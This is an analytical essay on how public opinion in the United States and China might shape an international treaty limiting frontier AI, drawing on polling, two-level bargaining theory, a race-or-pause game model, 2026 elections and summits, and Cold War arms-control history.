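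*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) compared parallel surveys in the United States and China. In both countries, people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's government least. People who thought AI benefited society, and those who supported international cooperation, had more trust in a wide range of actors, including the rival. A campaign that tries to win support for a treaty by persuading people that AI is harmful could therefore have trouble if it also makes them less trusting. But the link is only a correlation, and it may exist because some people are more trusting in general.

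Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. A warning about AI that focuses on what China might build could likewise increase public support for developing AI.

Climate research is more encouraging. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for limiting their own country's use of fossil fuels only if others did the same. Many people wanted their country to act regardless. In experiments published in 2019, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that other countries' failures to keep their climate promises did little to weaken support for the Paris Agreement in the United States or China.

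People probably would not be so patient about AI. A country that cuts its emissions while a rival does not puts itself at a disadvantage, but it gives the rival little power over it. If it stopped training more capable AI, it could be dominated by a rival that secretly continued. People who best understand the case for a treaty may see this most clearly, because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also seem to give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage.

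The nuclear freeze may be a closer comparison. Americans' support for freezing American and Soviet nuclear weapons depended heavily on the terms. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, about seven in ten supported a freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union with greater nuclear strength. Support grew if the freeze would leave the two sides equal.

### Inspection and enforcement

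In 1982, Americans worried about cheating as much as they did about Soviet superiority. In the same poll, most opposed a freeze if either country could cheat undetected. People who worry about cheating have a reason to want inspections, because inspectors would watch the rival too. Accepting inspections may therefore make the other concessions easier to accept.

The limited survey evidence on AI is consistent with this. Gallego and colleagues offered options ranging from no enforcement to global enforcement, and found strong support for some ways of enforcing an international agreement. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) asked 3,610 registered voters about a possible international organisation that would oversee large-scale AI projects much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear energy. The voters, who also read arguments for and against the idea, favoured it.

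The Program for Public Consultation has also asked about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets themselves. Its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 74% of Americans, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, favoured a version in which a UN agency would monitor and enforce the ban. Overall support was 81% in 2024, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The 2024 survey covered registered voters and the later one covered adults in general, so part of the fall may be due to the change in who was surveyed.

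Respondents judged the ban and the UN agency together, so we can't tell from the 74% whether inspection raised or lowered support. Respondents also had little reason to imagine inspectors in their own country. None of these surveys measured whether Americans would accept Chinese inspectors, or whether Chinese people would accept American ones, although MIRI's plan would require both. A conjoint experiment could easily test this by randomly varying whether national officials, a UN agency or joint teams from both countries would inspect data centres, while keeping the rest of the treaty the same.

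Li's results suggest that the inspectors' nationality would matter, since both publics trust the rival least. The preference for an agreement written by the UN rather than by either country also suggests this. But people might think a neutral inspector is less likely than their own officials to catch a rival's cheating. They may prefer UN inspectors at home and their own country's inspectors abroad, which a treaty can't give both countries.

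People often support punishing countries that break their promises. Tingley and Tomz found significant support for economic sanctions against countries that pollute too much and for shaming them in international meetings, especially if those countries were violating a treaty. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013), in conjoint experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, found that a small sanction for countries that missed their emissions targets made a climate agreement more popular. Neither study tested anything like the cyberattacks or military operations that MIRI's draft would allow in the extreme case, and people who support sanctions might not support bombing a country's data centres.

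Opponents could also attack the terms. In an experiment with 1,219 Americans, published in 2022, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that critical arguments could reduce support for the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. Inspections would be easy for critics of an AI treaty to attack, and a poll that only mentions inspections can't measure how much support would remain after months of such criticism.

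### Money

Bechtel and Scheve's experiments give the clearest evidence on how people react to the price of an international agreement. Each proposed climate agreement stated a monthly cost for an average household, and support fell as that cost rose. Support was higher when more countries took part and when the costs were divided according to a common idea of fairness, such as basing each country's share on what it could afford or how much it polluted. These features had similar effects in all four countries studied, although overall support for climate action differed among them.

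People sometimes support a proposal that would cost them money. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries about a worldwide carbon price that would fund equal cash payments to everyone. Strong majorities supported it. Many people in rich countries would lose money under the scheme, yet about three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans were in favour.

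Support for such schemes also doesn't seem to require that people think about the problem often. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,000 people in eleven countries, including the United States, Russia and Japan. Global inequality was not a prominent concern for them, but they saw it as a significant injustice. Campaigners for an AI treaty might find this somewhat encouraging, because few American voters rank AI among their most important issues. However, it is easier for people to support a scheme in a survey than to support a government that makes them pay for it.

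Unlike the cost of a carbon price, much of the cost of an AI agreement would be forgone economic growth, and people may object less to missing out on income they never had than to paying a new tax. Some losses would be easier to see, such as a fall in the value of pensions invested in AI companies. Governments might also have to pay for inspectors, compensate the owners of data centres or offer money to countries that joined. None of the AI experiments told people what an agreement would cost them in dollars or yuan, so nobody knows how much either public would pay.

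## How public opinion limits or widens what governments can agree

Governments often ignore survey majorities, particularly when few people base their vote on the issue. An international agreement also needs at least two governments, so a change of opinion in one country can make a deal easier or harder, depending on what the other will accept.

### When governments follow opinion

In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared American polls from 1935 to 1979 with what the government did afterwards. They found 357 cases in which opinion had changed significantly. Policy stayed the same in about a third of them. When policy did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, compared with half if the two were unrelated. Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in 2003 and concluded that opinion affects policy in about three quarters of the cases researchers examine,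 and that the effect is larger when the issue matters more to the public.

Much the same pattern could appear if politicians lead opinion instead of following it. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson avoided this problem with an experiment in New Mexico in 2008. They surveyed residents about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported a similar result on foreign policy in 2020. Members of Israel's parliament were more willing to approve a hypothetical military operation when told that the public supported it.

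Organised interests compete with the public for politicians' attention. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and reported in 2014 that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the analysis accounted for wealthy people and interest groups. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien disputed this in 2017, finding that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same proposals and that the rich got their way in only 53% of the disagreements. On foreign policy, Lawrence Jacobs and Page found in 2005 that business leaders had the most influence and the general public had little. An AI treaty would be foreign policy and would also regulate a rich industry, so voters would probably need to care about it a great deal to outweigh the companies.

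An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 suggests why a worried public might still put little pressure on politicians. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% of adults thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI, though some of them would probably disapprove of him on any subject. Few people thought that either party would handle AI better, so a voter who is unhappy about it has no obvious party to switch to.

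Trump also has less to fear from his own supporters. About three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Republicans were more likely to consider competition with China highly important. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Only 11% chose the president, who would have to negotiate a treaty.

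The AI industry is divided, which may give public opinion more influence on policy. Fortune reports that the leaders of some companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A politician who favours limits can now side with both most voters and part of the industry.

### Whether AI moved votes in the 2026 midterms

American candidates backed by AI money did badly in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. Groups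 linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million of this supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost after her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. The results also have simpler explanations. The AP Voter Poll found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). In NBC's exit polls, voters cared most about the economy (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). Most Republicans backed by AI money lost, regardless of which network had supported them. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans whom Public First supported should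 have done better.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a known winner. The count includes races in which cryptocurrency companies spent money, so it can't isolate a reaction against AI.

The most direct evidence on voters' motives comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In its exit polls, over half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important issue. Only 6% of voters had ranked AI among their top two issues in the summer, but it is much easier to call a named issue "a major factor" than to rank it above the economy. Large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign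 issue, opponents of local construction backed the winning Democrat, Sherrod Brown (CBS News, 2026).

This pattern would appear even if data centres had changed no votes. In the Annenberg survey from June and July, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their area. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans had voted, all for their own party, then 69 / (69 + 54), or 56%, of the opponents would have voted Democratic. Most Republicans in the CBS polls opposed a local data centre and still voted Republican, so for them, at least, party mattered more than data centres.

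The most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who wanted safeguards could vote for either man.

Politicians may respond to what they think happened, whether or not the exit polls can prove it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the election that the super PACs were already changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties. Members of Congress who believe that AI money lost Graham a Senate seat may avoid it next time. But they would be drawing a lesson about data centres, which they can address with local planning rules and electricity prices. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact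 How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late-September survey in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% expected people to keep little or no control of it. The exit polls don't show that those fears decided anyone's vote.

### Two negotiations at once

In 1988 Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. Governments negotiate with each other, and each must also win approval at home from whoever can block the deal, such as a legislature, a ruling party or the armed forces. Putnam called the agreements a government could get approved at home its win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

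Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. He thought each government acted only because it had both the deal and a domestic faction that already wanted the measure. On this account, governments can agree a treaty without an enthusiastic majority in each country, because foreign concessions can help a minority inside government win an argument it was losing.

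Suppose countries A and B are negotiating limits on AI, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt). A's public prefers 8 and B's prefers 3. Each government can sign only terms within a certain distance of what its public prefers. That distance is the public's tolerance.

| Situation | A accepts | B accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both publics tolerate a distance of 2 | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | None |
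| Fear of having no agreement widens both tolerances to 3 | 5 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| A's public also comes to prefer 9.5 | 6.5 to 10 | 0 to 6 | None |
| B's public then comes to prefer 4.5 | 6.5 to 10 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 6.5 to 7.5 |

A deal is possible whenever

A's preference − B's preference ≤ A's tolerance + B's tolerance.

Growing concern in A has two opposite effects. It makes having no agreement look worse, so A will accept a wider range of terms, but it also makes A's public want stricter terms, which moves A away from B. It makes agreement easier only if the first effect is larger. In B, both effects make agreement easier, as long as B still wants weaker terms than A. If the example is right, campaigners can do the most good in the country whose public is less worried. Available polling suggests that this is probably China, where foreign campaigners have the least access.

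The third row of the table assumes that an alarmed public would reject a weak treaty, which is questionable. If no agreement means no limits, a treaty at 6 is much closer to what A's public wants than no treaty is, so the public should accept it. People would refuse only if they thought a weak treaty was worse than none, perhaps because it would create false confidence or use up the one chance to get a strong one. In AIPI's results, support for a temporary ban fell sharply when mandatory standards were the alternative, which suggests that most Americans don't think this way. Committed activists may be less flexible than the average voter, and they are the most likely to contact a senator.

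A single scale also hides disagreements about particular terms, such as foreign inspections, which greater concern might not resolve.

Negotiators can sometimes widen the range of agreements that could win approval at home without changing anyone's mind about the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests making agreements easier to leave, because governments' views of AI may change quickly and they are more likely to sign if they can see a way out. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The right to withdraw might reassure a sceptical public but worry a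 frightened one, because a rival could also withdraw.

Finke also assumes that governments that believe more strongly in the danger will care less about protecting their sovereignty, and points to the inspections that states accepted under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would be an example of tolerance widening, as in the second row. But the argument depends on what the signatories believe, and voters may not share that belief.

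### Leverage and the cost of backing down

A small win-set can be an advantage. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that negotiators who can't give way may get better terms than those who can. One of his examples was an American government whose position Congress had fixed by law. Its negotiating partners could see that it couldn't concede, so they had to make concessions themselves if they wanted a deal.

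In the example with possible deals from 5 to 6, A's negotiator might convince B that A's legislature would reject anything below 5.9. B would then have to accept nearly 6 or get no deal. But if B's negotiator has promised the public to refuse anything above 5.1, the two negotiators have blocked a deal that both countries wanted. The tactic also fails if the other side thinks the constraint is a bluff. In the case studies that Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Putnam published in 1993, few negotiators gained much by deliberately limiting what they could accept.

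The American constitution makes such a claim believable because it requires two thirds of the Senate to consent to a formal treaty. A president who wanted strict limits on AI could truthfully tell China that the Senate would reject a weak treaty. The Senate could also serve as an excuse for a president who wanted no limits.

Leaders can also limit their own options by accident. James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down faces an "audience cost" at home, because voters see the leader as incompetent or dishonourable. In Tomz's 2007 survey experiments, Americans approved less of a president who threatened to use force and didn't than of one who had stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard questioned in 2011 how much this matters outside surveys, since leaders usually keep their threats vague and voters often care more about the policy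 than about consistency.

If audience costs do apply to AI, a leader who has told voters that the country must beat China will find it harder to sign an agreement to stop racing. Chatham House's interviewee described a similar commitment trap in India and Pakistan. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that Americans were more forgiving when a president said that new information justified backing down, and a serious AI accident could provide such information. In experiments published in 2019, Michaela Mattes and Weeks also found that leaders with a hawkish reputation lost less support than doves when they pursued conciliatory policies. If Trump wanted an agreement, he might therefore be able to sign terms that would have hurt a Democratic president.

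### Public opinion in China

Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive elections, but they do worry about unrest. In a study published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu posted requests for help with social assistance to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and the share rose by around ten percentage points when the request hinted that people might take collective action. National policy can also change after protests. China abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, days after demonstrations in several cities, although the economy was also suffering and the virus was already spreading out of control.

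A government can partly control how much public anger other countries see. Jessica Chen Weiss's *Powerful Patriots* (2014) compares two crises between China and the United States. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Chinese officials allowed large protests. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, they prevented protests. Weiss argues that permitting protests shows resolve because they are risky to stop once they start, while preventing them leaves room for compromise. This applies Schelling's point to a state that can partly choose when to limit its own room to compromise.

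In China, an AI agreement would mainly need the approval of the party leadership, the military and perhaps large technology companies, whose views are harder to observe than the public's. State media could prepare the public for a treaty faster than an American president could, and Chinese enthusiasm for AI products need not prevent this. Foreign inspectors might be harder for the public to accept, because nationalists could portray American officials inside Chinese data centres as a humiliation. The government could suppress that criticism, but doing so would take effort and damage its credibility.

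Public education campaigns are therefore a less certain route to a treaty in China than in the United States. Advisers the Chinese leadership already trusts may matter more. American public opinion still matters to Chinese negotiators, because they have to judge whether the next US president would keep this one's promises.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

The two-level game model explains what governments can sign, but it assumes they want a deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, examines when a purely self-interested state would prefer to stop racing. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but readers can check the paper's algebra for themselves.

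Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the other state gets 0 if the winner takes everything. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case both states get −*C*. The number *C* measures how bad that catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe win would be.

Suppose the two are equally capable. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, so its expected payoff is

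0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This falls below 0.5 when *C* is more than about 1.6, and neither state then gains by breaking a mutual pause. But if the other state is already racing, a state benefits from stopping alone only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. Between these two values, both a mutual race and a mutual pause are stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

A lead changes the results. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these values of *C*:

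| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on trust | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both race or both pause, depending on trust | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the other races | Above 3.6 |

The state that is behind is harder to persuade. When the leader has a 73% chance of winning, it will keep to a mutual pause if *C* is above 0.4, but the other state will do so only if *C* is above 2.8. As in the example with countries A and B, raising concern helps most in the less willing country. Doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence also make pausing more attractive. When neither state has a lead, doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8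 and 2.2.

Anyone who thinks that losing control would mean extinction will probably put *C* far above all these numbers, which makes a moratorium look easy. That result depends partly on several assumptions. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely. With a 5% risk and everything else unchanged, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. "Pause" also has an unusual meaning, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the contest, but does so safely. The states lose none of the benefits of superintelligence under this moratorium, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would have them forgo those benefits for decades. Another assumption is that a state cannot pretend to pause while racing in secret, so inspections are unnecessary.

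The paper's treatment of *C* is the part most relevant to public understanding. The calculations use a single true value for both states, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on the value they perceive, and argue that this perceived value is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the next month. They leave differing beliefs and domestic politics to future work.

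A government's policy can differ widely from public opinion. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although Americans had not become less concerned about AI. The *C* that matters is the one perceived by the people who decide, and voters affect it only if they change those people's beliefs or make racing politically damaging.

*C* is also a ratio. Someone who learns that superintelligence would be more powerful than they had thought may raise their estimates of both the harm from a catastrophe and the benefit of winning, so that *C* stays the same. They will favour a pause only if their worry about losing control grows more than their eagerness to win. For the same reason, vivid demonstrations of what AI can do could make officials more interested in the subject without making them more willing to stop.

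### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China began discussing AI risk again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed a dialogue between the governments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, identify the turning point as Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. They don't mention public opinion as a cause.

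Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the first written commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that its working groups might still keep disputes from escalating.

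Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that both countries should prevent risks from AI and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

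Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limit on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

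All of these commitments are close to 0 on the scale from 0 to 10. The governments agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in decisions that their own generals would probably not want to hand over to machines. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly argue that when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, each side already thought the restraint was a good idea, so they negotiated only when and where to announce it. Terms this mild fit inside almost any win-set, and none of them needed a Senate vote.

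Public concern may still have contributed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the September summit came days after polls in which most Americans called AI a real danger to humanity, and after weeks in which prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter rules. But the summer's AI incidents could have alarmed the public, the prominent people and the two governments separately. Trump also warned against regulation in Shenzhen two weeks after his party lost Congress, which would need explaining if voters had pushed him into the talks.

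Comparing the United States and China also fails to support the theory that public concern is the main influence on what leaders say about AI. Surveys suggest that Americans are more worried about AI than Chinese people are, yet Xi called for human control while Trump spoke against regulation. Xi's words committed him to little, and a country that is behind has its own reasons to want the leading country to slow down. Still, if the theory were right, Trump should have been the more cautious of the two.

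Domestic politics is easier to see in what the talks left out. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Some members of Congress want even tougher limits on what American companies can sell to China. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to exclude export controls and model access, along with any exchange of concessions. That would protect the talks from opponents in Washington, but it would also leave the United States with little to offer China in return for limits on Chinese AI.

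## Whether public concern came first in past agreements on dangerous technologies

Governments have limited dangerous technologies by treaty before, sometimes after years of demands from a frightened public. The five agreements below differ in how much people knew, who pressed for a deal and how much governments gave up. The United States joined four of them but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, although most Americans told pollsters they wanted action.

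### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The explosions spread radioactive dust, called fallout. An American test in the Pacific in 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and helped kill one of the crew.

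*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the fallout scare of the 1950s in the United States. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959 strontium-90, which the body stores in bones and teeth as it does calcium, was turning up in wheat and milk, and scientists were warning of leukaemia and bone cancer. Parents could see how a distant bomb could harm their children without knowing any nuclear physics. Few people today could explain as clearly how a superintelligence would harm them.

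Opposition to nuclear testing grew years before the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The campaign group SANE began advertising against the tests in 1957, and by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a moratorium that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had started the previous year. Foreign opinion also worried the American government. President Eisenhower told his advisers in 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* calls public concern a key factor behind the moratorium. Burr and Montford also point to the Soviet Union's announcement of its own halt in March 1958 and to advice from Eisenhower's scientists that a ban would leave the United States ahead.

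Writers sometimes give the baby tooth studies too much credit. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's decision to suspend tests, but the suspension began in October 1958 and the survey's laboratory was not working until 1961. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports 50 times as much strontium-90 in the baby teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950. Nobody could have known that before the treaty, because the younger children still had their baby teeth. In 1963 the survey did announce a 30-fold rise since 1951, and a physician from Washington University presented its results to the Senate. This may have helped with ratification, but by then the governments had been negotiating for five years.

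The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helps to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union finally agreed to the 1963 test ban treaty, though it seems to have frightened leaders for longer than it frightened the public. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reports that in April 1963 only 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure in the 1950s and 1960s. The share who expected one within five years had fallen from 53% in September 1961 to 24%. People can worry about war without expecting one soon. In 1959 only 19% expected a world war within five years, yet 64% called war the country's most urgent problem. Still, the treaty came after the public's expectation of war had fallen sharply.

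A week before the final talks in Moscow, Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found 17% of Americans opposed to a ban. Of the 73% in favour, 47 points were unconditional and 26 depended on such things as inspection or Russia keeping its word. Only 10 points of the unconditional support came from people who gave fallout as their reason, while 17 came from people who wanted to prevent nuclear war or "world suicide". And 82% approved of the decision to resume American tests after the Soviet Union had resumed its own in 1961. Most people wanted a ban, but not one that only their own country obeyed. (Waging Nonviolence (2013) reports that 80% opposed the treaty that August, which is hard to reconcile with these figures or with the wide approval that Burr and Montford describe.)

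The negotiators originally wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes from a distance, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year and later for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space without entering the other's territory, so the treaty banned those and still allowed underground tests. Fear of fallout was also a reason for this compromise, so it is hard to say whether public concern or the inspection dispute did more to shape it.

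Kennedy and Khrushchev also had strategic motives for the test ban treaty. Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and struggling to pay for the arms race. The journalist I. F. Stone, writing in *The New York Review of Books*, doubted that public opinion would have produced the treaty without that pressure on Khrushchev and the shock of the missile crisis. Higuchi, in *Political Fallout*, puts more weight on the worldwide dispute over the science of fallout, which made fallout a hazard that people would not accept.

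Wittner's best evidence of an activist's influence in 1963 is the role of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and proposed the conciliatory speech that restarted the talks. Few campaigners have such access, although Wittner argues that leading a movement gave Cousins more influence.

Fallout dropped sharply after the 1963 test ban treaty, though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. The arms race continued with underground tests. Boyer notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though the earlier period included a moratorium of almost three years. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had recommended the treaty to senators partly because it would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". Public interest fell steeply, and by 1965 only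 16% of Americans called war the most urgent problem.

Stone thought the campaign had worked because strontium-90 threatened people's own children, whereas "constant predictions of cosmic disaster produce a yawn". Once the milk was safer, many supporters lost interest in the weapons themselves. Soares and Yudkowsky fear the same outcome from AI campaigns about more familiar harms.

### Protest and the missiles in Europe

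In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new nuclear missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet missiles, while also offering Moscow talks. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the NATO missiles in Bonn, London and other cities. In the United States, a defence researcher, Randall Forsberg, launched a campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* how churches, professional groups and unions joined the peace movement in backing this "freeze". In November 1982 voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held statewide votes.

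In 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker) recounts that Reagan stressed at the signing that the treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, while earlier treaties had only codified the status quo. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Each country also let the other's inspectors visit at short notice and keep a permanent team outside one of its missile plants, which Khrushchev would never have allowed.

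Historians disagree about how much the protesters influenced this. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, finds the first signs of their influence in early 1981, when West European leaders pressed a divided Reagan administration to resume talks on these missiles. That November, weeks after a huge demonstration in Bonn, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. At a Wilson Center event, Wittner argued that public opposition had led Reagan's team to favour the zero option and to drop plans to deploy the neutron bomb in Europe. A historian and a retired arms negotiator on the panel broadly agreed with him but disputed important points.

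In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) examined more than one case of American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. He found that protest contributed significantly to decisions to seek talks. This is better evidence than activists' memories, but it concerns entering talks rather than reaching agreement, and a government can start talks to quieten protesters and then refuse every compromise.

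Other accounts give the movement little credit. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* points out that the freeze campaign had faded by the end of 1984, three years before the treaty, and that American nuclear policy had not changed by then. NuclearBan.US is itself a campaign group, and credits boycotts of weapons companies instead. According to Peterson's *Peace through strength* (2011), many historians of Reagan's presidency largely ignore the protesters. Peterson also notes that former members wrote much of the freeze movement's history, and questions how much credit Wittner gives the movement. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a favourable review of Henry Maar's book on the movement's influence, illustrates the problem, since the reviewer had already made the same argument as Maar.

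The missile deployment is the hardest fact to explain for people who credit the protest movement with the agreement. European protesters tried to stop NATO from installing the missiles, but they failed. West Germany's pro-deployment government won an election in March 1983, and NATO began installing the missiles that November. The new missiles could reach Soviet territory in minutes, which gave Gorbachev a reason to trade. If the protesters had succeeded, NATO might have had much less to offer him.

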